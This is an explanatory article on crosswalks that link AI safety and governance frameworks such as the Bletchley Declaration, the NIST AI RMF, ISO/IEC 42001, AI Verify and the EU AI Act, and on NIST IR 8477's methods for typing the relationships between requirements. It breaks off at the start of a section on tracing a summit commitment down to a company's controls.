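# Crosswalks between AI safety and security frameworks: linking government declarations and standards to the controls organisations run

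## The frameworks at each level and why they overlap

AI safety and security frameworks are documents in which governments, regulators and standards bodies set out how to build and use artificial intelligence without causing harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation with its own AI principles, tracks well over a thousand AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding, as Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Frameworks range from declarations that governments agree at summits to numbered lists of checks for a software team, but they often cover the same subjects, such as risk assessment, testing, human oversight and security. A crosswalk is a table that links elements of one framework to elements of another, so that a company that already follows the first can see how much of the second it has covered.

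Frameworks fall roughly into two levels. Macro-level frameworks set goals or principles for countries or whole industries, while micro-level frameworks set out what a single organisation should do or test. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, used this split in a 2025 crosswalk analysis. They classed the Bletchley Declaration, White House orders and other actions on AI, and the Secure by Design principles as macro-level. They classed the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and Singapore's AI Verify as micro-level. The split is based on audience and detail rather than legal force, since all three micro-level examples are voluntary, whereas an executive order binds federal agencies.

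### Outcomes, controls and obligations

Suppose an online shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds and sometimes invents a refund policy. The shop wants to catch the invented policies before customers rely on them.

Under Measure 2.4 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an organisation monitors how its AI system behaves in use. This is an outcome, a result that a framework sets out without specifying how to achieve it. The shop could achieve it in many ways. For example, a support manager could read 100 randomly chosen conversations every Monday, count the wrong answers about refunds, and switch the chatbot off if there are more than two. This procedure is a control, a specific action that an organisation takes to reduce a risk and can show it has taken. The manager's dated score sheet is the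 evidence artefact, the record an auditor would ask to see.

An obligation is the smallest requirement in a framework that an assessor can check on its own. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has an entry on operation and monitoring under which the shop must define and document how it will run and watch a system in use. Those few words already hold two obligations, because the shop could settle on a routine and never write it down. (ISO calls such entries "controls" as well, though they are a good deal more general than the Monday review.)

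A crosswalk between the two documents would put Measure 2.4 in one column and the ISO entry in the other, and published crosswalks have much the same layout. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), from the US standards committee INCITS, sets the AI RMF's category on accountability and trained staff beside two clauses of an ISO standard on impact assessment, "Allocating responsibilities" and "Approval process". The table has no column for how the two sides are related. *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025), from Secure Controls Framework, which publishes a large catalogue of controls, does have one. It lists the first AI RMF category, an outcome under which risk policies "are in place, transparent, and implemented effectively", as one that "intersects with" a control on publishing security and data protection documents, meaning that the two partly overlap but neither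 contains the other.

### Declarations, orders and principles

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Most of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones at the time. The governments named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intent, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also listed familiar concerns such as fairness, privacy, transparency and bias. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding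 of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country.

The Declaration has no legal force. The UK government published it as a policy paper, with no ratification procedure, no penalties and no body to check compliance. The signatories also expressly allowed for approaches that differ with national circumstances and law. The Declaration has no expiry date, so the 2023 text still stands in late 2026.

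Executive orders are instructions from the US president to federal agencies, and they reach companies mostly indirectly, through what the agencies then buy, demand or publish. President Biden signed the order on Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), the order set up a monitoring regime for the development of advanced models, funded work on watermarking and tracing the origin of content, and directed resources to methods for testing models for dangerous capabilities. President Trump rescinded the order, and with it the macro-level goal, in January 2025, but the micro-level guidance it had promoted, the AI RMF, stayed in use, as Dhiman points out.

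Trump has since issued his own AI orders. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House website, they began in January 2025 with an order clearing away regulatory barriers. Orders in July 2025 covered faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology. The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025, bringing 15 federal agencies together to apply AI to science, and work on frontier security came in 2026. These goals lean towards speed and competition. Someone tracing safety controls back to US federal policy probably finds fewer provisions to link them to than in 2024.

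In the newest order, on 29 September 2026, Trump directed agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a proper definition for Congress. NIST's pages and documents so far mix the two terms. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by 30 September 2026 but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name, while a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, uses "SI systems". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes a terminology challenge for governance programmes, with legal definitions unchanged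 for now. The change creates a small practical problem for crosswalk authors, because a keyword search for "AI" now misses federal documents about the same technology.

The Secure by Design principles are voluntary cybersecurity guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published in April 2023 and expanded that October. There are three principles: software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes instead of relying on customers to patch and configure products securely; they should be radically transparent and accountable about flaws; and their senior leaders should make security a business goal. The agencies wrote the principles for the whole software industry, and CISA treats AI as software to which they apply.

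### Frameworks for a single organisation

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) has two parts. The first covers how to think about AI risk and names the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Crosswalks nearly always use the second part, the Core, which has four functions divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

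| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes the system's purpose, users and possible impacts | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests, analyses and tracks the risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Puts resources into treating the risks, in order of priority | 4 | 13 |

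Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to one system at one stage of its life. The subcategories are outcomes, like Measure 2.4 in the chatbot example. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and a separate Playbook suggests ways to reach each outcome. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and proposes more than 200 actions, each tied to the four functions. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

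In August 2026 NIST was still offering version 1.0 of the base document, with a notice that a revision was in progress. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed NIST to remove the document's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction affects the Core, because the third Govern category covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST drops or rewords that category, every crosswalk with a row for it will need a correction.

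ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its processes, and an outside body can certify the organisation against it. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, in the same order as the older standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and quality (ISO 9001). Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38, but it must state which ones it has included or left out, and why. Annex B explains how to implement the controls, and Annex C lists sources of risk specific to AI, such as a model whose performance drifts over time.

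Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. They attest to the organisation's processes. Dhiman stresses that the standard leaves open what counts as a high or unacceptable risk, which has to come from context, contract or law. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but much less evidence that any given model is safe. The 2023 edition is still in use, and ISO and IEC have added related standards, such as ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment in 2025.

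AI Verify sits closest to the software. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its data protection commission announced it in May 2022 as a testing framework with a toolkit to run it. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by a privacy think tank, lists its 11 principles under five headings:

- transparency about the use of AI
- understanding how a model reaches a decision (explainability, repeatability)
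- safety and resilience (safety, security, robustness)
- fairness (fairness, data governance)
- human management and oversight (accountability, human agency, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being)

A company checks itself against these principles in two ways. For some, the toolkit runs a technical test on the model, such as comparing its results across groups of people. For others, the company works through process checks and records what it has done. IMDA wanted companies to show measured performance to customers and partners, so the toolkit has no pass mark and industry sets the thresholds. The first version supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns to classify or predict from labelled examples, so it would not have covered the refund chatbot. Singapore has since moved the framework towards generative AI. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a public list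 of mappings, includes one from May 2025 in which IMDA linked AI Verify to the Generative AI Profile.

### The EU AI Act beside them

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, spans both levels because it sets policy for 27 countries and imposes detailed duties on individual companies. It is binding law, though lawmakers have postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

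The Act regulates individual AI systems according to their purpose, and assigns different duties to the provider who puts a system on the market, the deployer who uses it, the importer and the distributor. It bans a few practices. Systems for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control count as high-risk, and their providers need a risk management system, controls on training data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. A chatbot that answers refund questions would normally be subject only to a transparency duty, so that customers know they are talking to a machine.

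Nearly every item on the high-risk list has a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 and in the AI RMF, but each framework applies to something different. For a firm that sells software for sorting job applications, the Act makes risk assessment a condition of selling that product. ISO/IEC 42001 makes it a process that the firm must run and keep improving, whatever it sells, and the AI RMF treats it as a set of outcomes that the firm may choose to pursue.

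### How the overlap arose

The frameworks overlap partly because each body wrote its guidance under its own mandate. NIST answered to Congress, IMDA to the government of Singapore, and ISO and IEC to their national members, whose experts have to reach consensus. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write their own standards to support a draft law. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), identifies this request as one cause of overlapping but slightly different technical requirements, because ISO and IEC were already developing international standards on the same subjects. The ICC also blames committees that start new projects when they could amend an existing standard, and participants who use the drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests. The ICC represents businesses,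 which would like fewer schemes to comply with, but its first point is easy to confirm from the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Comments close on NIST's concept paper for the AI RMF |
| April 2022 | Comments close on the first draft of the AI RMF |
| May 2022 | Singapore announces AI Verify |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases AI RMF 1.0 and, the same day, crosswalks to a draft ISO/IEC standard and to the proposed EU AI Act |
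| May 2023 | The European Commission requests standards for an AI Act still under negotiation |
| October 2023 | NIST and IMDA publish a crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify; the G7 publishes a code of conduct for AI developers; Biden signs his order |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act |
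| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |

Everything on that list from Biden's order to ISO/IEC 42001 falls within about nine weeks. Teams working this close together could not build on each other's finished texts. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) could draw only on a final draft of the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk, and a revised version did not follow until August 2025. According to FPF, NIST was still organising public working groups for the AI RMF when Singapore's AI Verify appeared, and the contact that followed between the two teams led to the crosswalk of October 2023. By then both documents existed, each with its own structure and numbering.

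The frameworks were also written for different readers. The Declaration was meant for ministers, ISO/IEC 42001 for compliance managers, and AI Verify for test engineers. New audiences still lead to new frameworks. In 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued one for its bank examiners. Its topics include risk classification, human oversight, data governance, third-party risk, testing and documentation (OCC, 2026). The AI RMF already covers all of these, but examiners need them explained in terms of credit decisions and payments.

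Frameworks with very different authors resemble each other closely because they draw on common sources. One is ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk in organisations. Dhiman traces its influence through ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI, to the four functions of the AI RMF and the management cycle of ISO/IEC 42001. The other is the set of AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019 and that 38 member countries, nine others and the EU now support. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's and took over the OECD's definition of "AI actors". The G7 stated that its code builds on the OECD principles. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that every general issue the Bletchley Declaration lists, except manipulated or deceptive content, had already featured in earlier agreements such as the OECD's.

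Frameworks can use the same word for different ideas, though, as the AI Act and NIST's AI RMF do with "risk". Dhiman argues that the AI Act belongs to a separate, legal tradition. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list drawn up in advance. Under the AI RMF, the organisation assesses the risk by examining the system in its setting, and keeps doing so. A bank could find few errors and little bias in its credit-scoring model and rate it a modest risk by NIST's method, but the model would still be high-risk in the EU. A crosswalk row that links the two risk assessments correctly matches the activities, but it could badly mislead a reader into expecting the same result from both.

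### Why the levels need linking

The governments at Bletchley wanted frontier developers to test their systems for safety, but their declaration set no test, threshold or deadline, so an auditor cannot judge a company against it. Most of the steps needed to get from the declaration to a test report already exist in micro-level frameworks.

Tracing a control back to the goal it serves is just as hard. The support manager's score sheet proves that someone reads 100 conversations a week, but it doesn't show whether the practice serves consumer protection, safety or some other public goal, or whether the shop will still need it once the law changes. A ministry that wants to know if companies are acting on a summit commitment has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because there are thousands of controls and no labels connecting them to the commitment.

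Overlapping frameworks can also make companies do the same work twice. In Dhiman's account, a company's security team takes on ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of its existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the engineers adopt the AI RMF for their own risk work, and the lawyers read the AI Act by themselves. The company ends up with separate AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports, all describing the same products. The ICC likewise warns that duplicate standards and compliance schemes raise the cost of doing business across borders. Neither account measures that cost, and a firm with one chatbot may hardly notice it. The duplication is more plausible for a company selling a high-risk system in several markets, since each framework has its own paperwork.

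A good crosswalk lets such a company reuse one record. In the mapping between AI Verify and the AI RMF, for example, Singapore's process check 9.1.1, on accountability, appears under two Govern categories, so the evidence a company gathers for it can support both. The mapping does not establish how fully the evidence supports them. NIST cautions on its public list of crosswalks that including a mapping does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

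## How two requirements are compared and their relationship recorded

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may want to know whether it already has the inventory of AI systems described in Govern 1.6 of the AI RMF. NIST's website has a crosswalk between the two documents that lists five ISO entries next to Govern 1.6. The table does not show whether those entries add up to an inventory, make up part of one, or only concern a related subject.

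Cybersecurity mappings had the same fault for years. In February 2024 NIST published a method for correcting it in Internal Report (IR) 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan 2024). In one of the report's examples, someone has linked a standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2, the account management control in NIST's security catalogue. The link alone doesn't show whether the two controls are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether a company needs one before it can carry out the other, so anyone using the mapping still has to read both documents.

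Under the NIST method, the mapper documents the mapping's purpose, chooses a vocabulary for describing links, and then compares the elements pair by pair, starting with a sample. Scarfone and colleagues designed the method for NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications but expect it to work for other subjects. It covers requirements written in ordinary prose, which people have to interpret, but not individual software settings, which a machine can compare unaided.

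### Stating what the mapping is for

The mapper first writes a use case, which records five assumptions. For the company with the ISO certificate, they might look like this:

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Who will use the mapping, and what they know | Compliance managers who know ISO/IEC 42001 but not the AI RMF |
| Why they need it | To find out how much of an AI inventory the company already has |
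| Which types of element it links | ISO controls to an AI RMF outcome |
| Direction | From the controls to the outcome |
| How exhaustive it is | Only the strongest direct links |

A sentence or two is enough to record all this. Whether two requirements should be linked can depend on the crosswalk's purpose. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 has an entry on the people and skills behind an AI system. Someone planning training for the inventory team would want it linked to Govern 1.6, while someone who only needs a list of systems could omit the link.

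Scarfone and colleagues advise against recording every indirect or tenuous link, because the useful ones become hard to find. They also prefer to create a separate mapping for each type of element rather than one large table that mixes roles, controls and outcomes.

### The four relationship styles

A relationship style is a fixed vocabulary for describing links between requirements. IR 8477 defines four: concept crosswalk, structural mapping, set theory mapping and supportive mapping. Mappers may define their own, but NIST prefers that they contact it first, because each additional vocabulary makes mappings harder to combine.

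A concept crosswalk records that two elements are related, but not how. It is quick to make and works well for pointing readers to further information. A working group can also use one as a first draft, agreeing on which pairs to link before discussing how they are related. The use case is especially important because it is the only clue to what a link means. NIST accepts concept crosswalks for its public list of AI RMF crosswalks and does not require a relationship type for listing.

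Structural mapping records the hierarchy inside a document. In the AI RMF Core, for example, Govern 1.6 is a child of the category Govern 1, which is a child of the function Govern. The Core has 91 of these parent-child links, one for each category and subcategory. Recording them takes no judgement, but they do not show whether a child is necessary for achieving its parent or is only one option.

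### Set relationships

Set theory mapping treats each element as a collection of everything it contains. Any two collections, A and B, have one of five relationship types. In the symbols below, A ∩ B is what the two have in common, A ∖ B is what is in A but not in B, and ∅ is an empty collection.

| Relationship type | In symbols | If a company has done everything in B |
|---|---|---|
| A is a subset of B | A ⊊ B | It has done all of A |
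| A is equal to B | A = B | It has done all of A |
| A is a superset of B | A ⊋ B | It has done part of A, namely B |
| A intersects with B | A ∩ B ≠ ∅, A ∖ B ≠ ∅ and B ∖ A ≠ ∅ | It has done some of A, but the label does not show which part |
| No relationship | A ∩ B = ∅ | It has done none of A |

The last column holds only if the mapper has compared what happens when an organisation carries out A and B. IR 8477 calls this a functional rationale. Under a semantic rationale, the mapper compares the meanings of the two texts, and under a syntactic rationale, only their wording. The mapper must state one of the three rationales with every set relationship, because the same pair can have a different relationship type under each.

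NIST's example comes from its Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework, which it modelled on the Cybersecurity Framework. Element PR.AC-1 of the Cybersecurity Framework and element PR.AC-P1 of the Privacy Framework both begin "Identities and credentials are issued, managed, verified, revoked, and audited". The text then refers to authorised "devices, users, and processes" in the cybersecurity element and "individuals, processes, and devices" in the privacy element.

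The two elements intersect under a syntactic rationale, because each contains a word that the other lacks. They are equal under a semantic rationale if "users" and "individuals" mean the same in their respective documents. If the Privacy Framework used "individuals" more broadly, to include people who never log in, PR.AC-1 would be a subset of the Privacy Framework element. NIST's published mapping records the pair as equal, with a semantic rationale.

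The next pair in the same mapping has a functional rationale. PR.AC-2 requires an organisation to manage and protect physical access to "assets", while the privacy element, PR.AC-P2, requires it to manage physical access to "data and devices". NIST classes PR.AC-2 as the superset, so a company that meets it for all its assets has also covered its data and devices. A company that has met only PR.AC-P2 may have more to do to meet PR.AC-2.

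Two subset links can also differ greatly in how much their elements share. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, describe an optional score for the strength of each relationship in a mapping submitted to NIST's online catalogue. The score is subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for calculating it. Keller and colleagues intend it only for mappings between documents at a similar level of detail, and tell mappers to enter "N/A" otherwise.

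### Supportive relationships

Supportive mapping records whether carrying out one element helps to achieve another. Its main relationship types are "supports" and its reverse, "is supported by". It also has "identical" for the same wording, "equivalent" for the same meaning in different words, "contrary" for elements that contradict each other in some respect, and "no relationship".

A mapper can add one of three properties to a "supports" link. The shop with the refund chatbot has an instance of each:

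- Example of: the manager's Monday review is an example of how to achieve Measure 2.4, because other ways of monitoring the chatbot would also do.
- Integral to: writing down the monitoring routine is integral to the ISO entry on operation and monitoring, because the shop cannot meet that entry without doing so.
- Precedes: the shop needs a written refund policy before the manager can mark any answer as wrong. Writing the policy precedes the review but is no part of it.

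One component can have different properties in relation to different outcomes. Scarfone and colleagues use a NIST project on connecting devices securely as an illustration. In that project, a certificate authority issues and signs digital certificates. The authority is an example of how to achieve PR.AC-1, since a signature is one mechanism for verifying credentials. It is integral to PR.AC-6, which includes binding identities to credentials, because in that design the signed certificate binds the two. A column in the project's table explains each link in a sentence.

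### Converting between styles

A mapper can turn any typed mapping into a concept crosswalk by deleting the types. Going the other way means examining every pair again. Most set relationships also convert automatically into supportive ones:

| Set relationship | Supportive relationship |
|---|---|
| A is a subset of B | A supports B (integral to) |
| A is equal to B | A is equivalent to B |
| A is a superset of B | A is supported by B (integral to) |
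| A intersects with B | No automatic conversion |

"Intersects with" does not convert to a single supportive type because it records that two elements overlap, but not what they share or how their remaining parts are related. Suppose one framework requires the shop to restrict access to chatbot conversations and keep them for a year, and another requires it to restrict access and delete them after 30 days. The two requirements intersect, since both restrict access, but in the supportive style they are contrary. If the second framework required staff training instead of deletion after 30 days, the requirements would still intersect, but they would not conflict, and each would help with part of the other. The set label is the same in both cases, so a program given only the label cannot choose the right supportive type.

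Even the permitted conversions need checking against the use case. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) classes Govern 1.1, on legal requirements involving AI, as a subset of its general control on legal and contractual compliance. The table converts this into a statement that no organisation can achieve legal compliance without managing legal requirements involving AI, which is reasonable only for organisations that use AI.

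### Choosing a style to suit the documents

Scarfone and colleagues recommend using set relationships to compare similar documents, such as two versions of one standard, or a standard and another derived from it. The elements of such documents are of the same type and about equally detailed, so it makes sense to ask whether one element contains the other.

The comparison fails when one document states outcomes and the other lists specific controls. The manager's Monday review is one way to achieve Measure 2.4, but the shop could equally run an automatic check on every conversation, so "supports (example of)" describes the link correctly. A mapper might instead call the review a subset of Measure 2.4 because the measure is broader. By the conversion table, that would make the review integral to the measure, meaning the shop could not achieve the outcome without it. The supportive style avoids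 this error, so it suits documents at different levels.

Set theory mapping also works best when few pairs merely intersect. The Secure Controls Framework uses it to link the AI RMF to its own catalogue, always with a functional rationale, and most of the links are "intersects with", the least informative type. Of the 49 links for Govern 1 and its seven subcategories, 42 are "intersects with" and seven are "subset of". Its mapping of ISO/IEC 42001 follows a similar pattern. The labels may well be accurate, and the catalogue's controls are worded so generally ("Mechanisms exist to...") that they are close to outcomes themselves. But a compliance manager using the mapping still has to look up most of the pairs.

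The strength scores in that mapping add little information. All seven subset links have a score of 10, and the intersecting links have either 5 or 8. Keller and colleagues envisaged a score that would separate a close subset from a distant one, but here every subset has the same score.

### Sampling, review and reasons

Before mapping everything, the mapper should map a representative sample in a plain spreadsheet and show it to other experts along with the use case. An unsuitable style is easy to change at this stage, and the experts may notice a bias or inconsistency that the mapper missed. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest comparing each pair in the opposite direction, even if the finished mapping will run only one way, because this sometimes reveals further relationships.

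The mapper then writes down the reason for every link. IR 8477 uses the word "rationale" for both this explanation and the choice between syntactic, semantic and functional, but an explanation is useful in any style. The mapper can check the link by putting the two elements into a full sentence, such as "the Monday review is one way of monitoring the chatbot in use". If the sentence sounds wrong, the link or its type is probably wrong too.

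The crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't record the reasons for its matches, which makes an error in it hard to resolve. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk, working from the final draft of the ISO standard, and NIST hosts it. In the row for Govern 3.2, which covers responsibility for overseeing AI systems, one entry reads "B.3.2 Management review inputs". The standard's table of contents, as Standards Australia reproduces it, lists "AI roles and responsibilities" at B.3.2 and "Management review inputs" at 9.3.2, so either the number or the title in the entry is wrong. Roles and responsibilities would fit the subject better, but without a brief explanation of the match, a reader can only guess which was intended.

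### Typing the AI inventory row

In the same crosswalk, Govern 1.6 concerns mechanisms for an inventory of AI systems, "resourced according to organizational risk priorities". The five entries next to it, B.4.2 to B.4.6, give guidance on implementing ISO's controls on resources for AI systems. According to *Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Controls* (2025), from the certification body ISOQAR, those controls make an organisation account for an AI system's resources so that it can understand and address the risks.

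Comparing the two requirements by wording can mislead, because they use similar words in different senses. In Govern 1.6, "resourced" means that the inventory has enough staff and money, while the ISO "resources" are the things an AI system consists of or depends on. Aviso Consultancy, a British firm that publishes guidance on the standard, lists these as system components, data, tools, computing equipment and people, whether they come from the organisation itself, its customers or third parties.

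The two documents do have something in common. In its Playbook for the AI RMF, NIST describes an inventory as an organised database of material about an organisation's AI systems. It may hold system documentation, data dictionaries, links to source code, incident response plans and the names of the people responsible. It should be able to answer a question about one model, such as when someone last refreshed it, and a question about all of them, such as how many are in use. A company with good ISO resource records already has some of this material. One defensible way of typing the links would be:

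| ISO/IEC 42001 entry | What the company documents | Closest inventory item in the Playbook | Link to Govern 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.4.2 Resource documentation | The system's resources as a whole | System documentation | Supports (example of) |
| B.4.3 Data resources | Data used at any stage of the system's life | Data dictionaries | Supports (example of) |
| B.4.4 Tooling resources | Algorithms, models and evaluation tools | Links to software or source code | Supports (example of) |
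| B.4.5 System and computing resources | Where the hardware is, its capacity and its environmental impact | None named | Weak support or no relationship |
| B.4.6 Human resources | People with the necessary expertise | Names and contact details | Supports (example of), weakly |

"Integral to" would be too strong for any of these links, since a company could list all its AI systems without having any of the five records. In set terms, with a functional rationale, Govern 1.6 intersects with most of the entries. It includes a complete list of systems and a budget in proportion to risk, which the entries lack, while the entries go into details such as the environmental impact of hardware. The B.4.5 row is a judgement call because the Playbook allows for any other information that helps with maintenance, and server locations might qualify. This makes it a good pair to include in the review sample.

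The types are much more useful to the shop than the bare crosswalk. Suppose the shop limited its ISO certificate to the refund chatbot and has perfect resource records for it, while its marketing team uses an AI image generator that nobody has recorded. From the untyped row, the shop could easily conclude that it has achieved Govern 1.6. From "Supports (example of)", with a sentence of explanation, it would learn that the records can help fill in an inventory entry but can't show that the list of systems is complete. The link in the opposite direction is also worth recording, because the shop can't document the resources of a system it doesn't know it has.

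The type of relationship alone may not be enough, though. The Secure Controls Framework links Govern 1.6 to four of its controls, which cover keeping inventories of AI and autonomous technologies and of technology assets in general, identifying critical assets, and classifying data and assets. All four links have the type "intersects with" and a strength of 5, even though the control on AI inventories is plainly the closest match and the one a company should check if it has time for only one.

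The crosswalk on NIST's site also lists the same five ISO entries next to Map 2.1, which concerns defining the tasks an AI system will support and the methods it will use, such as a classifier or a generative model. Tooling resources fit well there, since they include algorithms and models, but the connection with human resources is hard to see. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, has a much more precise link to B.4.5, whose guidance on computing resources mentions the hardware's impact on the environment. The table doesn't label the type of each relationship, so close links and distant ones look alike. Each of the 72 subcategories has at least one ISO counterpart, so the table shows complete coverage even though some of the matches are loose.

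### How granularity changes the result

Granularity is the level of detail at which a mapper divides up the documents. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk works with the subcategories of the AI RMF. The revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, from INCITS, works with whole functions and has only four rows. The categories lie in between, and NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005*, also from INCITS, uses those. Here is where a reader looking for the AI inventory ends up in each:

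| Crosswalk to | Part of the AI RMF in the row | ISO clauses in the row |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Govern | Leadership, integration, design, evaluation and a general clause on the risk process |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Govern 1 | General, recording and reporting, monitoring and review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Govern 1.6 | The five entries on resources |

The Govern row for ISO/IEC 23894 is too broad to answer a question about inventories, and it is also incomplete. One of its sub-clauses, "Allocating resources", could match the part of Govern 1.6 about staff and money. But the sub-clause closest to the inventory itself is probably "Identification of assets and their value", which NIST lists under Map, so someone who reads only the Govern row will miss it.

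The ISO side can be coarse as well. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps all five resource controls in ISO/IEC 42001, as one block, to item 12.1 of Singapore's testing framework. It doesn't show whether that item relates to all five controls or mainly to one.

Finer mappings take more work. Comparing the 72 subcategories with the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 means considering 2,736 pairs, while comparing the four functions with the same controls means considering 152. Scarfone and colleagues warn that mapping at the lowest level can take more time than is practical and produce detail that users neither need nor want. A manager who only wants to know whether two frameworks broadly overlap may find the four-row mapping more useful. The subcategory level is more suitable for reusing evidence or merging matched requirements into one set of controls, because each row is narrow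 enough to check.

A coarse mapping can also produce gaps that a finer one might close. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as not mapping to the AI RMF. This is understandable at the level of the four functions, since none is about communication as such. But a mapper working with subcategories would very likely have found counterparts. Govern 5.1 covers feedback from people outside the development team, Measure 4.1 covers consulting experts and users, and Manage 4.3 covers telling affected communities about incidents. The crosswalk itself places a neighbouring sub-clause, "Establishing communication and consultation", under Govern.

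Headings can create false gaps in typed mappings too. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) gives clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Leadership", the type "no relationship" and a strength of 0, because the row contains only a heading. Clause 5.1, "Leadership and commitment", has 19 links. Anyone who filtered the table to show only main clauses would conclude that the catalogue has no controls on leadership.

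## Tracing a summit commitment down to a company's controls

The Bletchley Declaration consists of about ten unnumbered paragraphs of diplomatic prose, with no headings to start a mapping from. Anyone who wants to link it to a company's controls must first pick a requirement out of the text.

In the most promising passage of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the governments affirmed that companies developing frontier AI, the most advanced models, have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety" of those models. They named safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as ways to meet that responsibility. They also encouraged all relevant actors to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities.

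### Splitting the commitment into parts

A requirement that someone can check needs an actor, an object, an action and some evidence that the action took place. The Bletchley passage has the first three, in outline:

| Part | What the governments wrote | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Developers of frontier AI, above all of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems | Which companies qualify |
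| Object | The safety of those systems, with misuse, loss of control and "serious, even catastrophic, harm" named elsewhere in the text | How much risk is too much |
| Action | Test, evaluate and take other appropriate measures | Which tests, when, and what to do about a bad result |
| Evidence | Nothing specific, only "context-appropriate" transparency about plans | Which records to keep and who may see them |

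Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Declaration, but the actors in the first row did not. The sentence therefore records what governments think developers ought to do, not a promise by developers. Some companies came a little closer to making a commitment on the summit's second day. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, ten companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI joined the leaders of ten countries and the EU in recognising the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China, which had agreed to the Declaration, was not among the ten countries.

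Because of the word "ensuring", the commitment holds at least two obligations, to test a model and to act on the results. A company that tests a model thoroughly, finds that it can help someone build a biological weapon and releases it anyway has met only the first. Good evidence for both would be a dated report that identifies the model, describes tests for severe risks, compares the results with a limit the company set beforehand, and names the person who approved the release. The governments didn't ask for such a report, so a mapper has to infer the need for one from the commitment's purpose.

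### The general route

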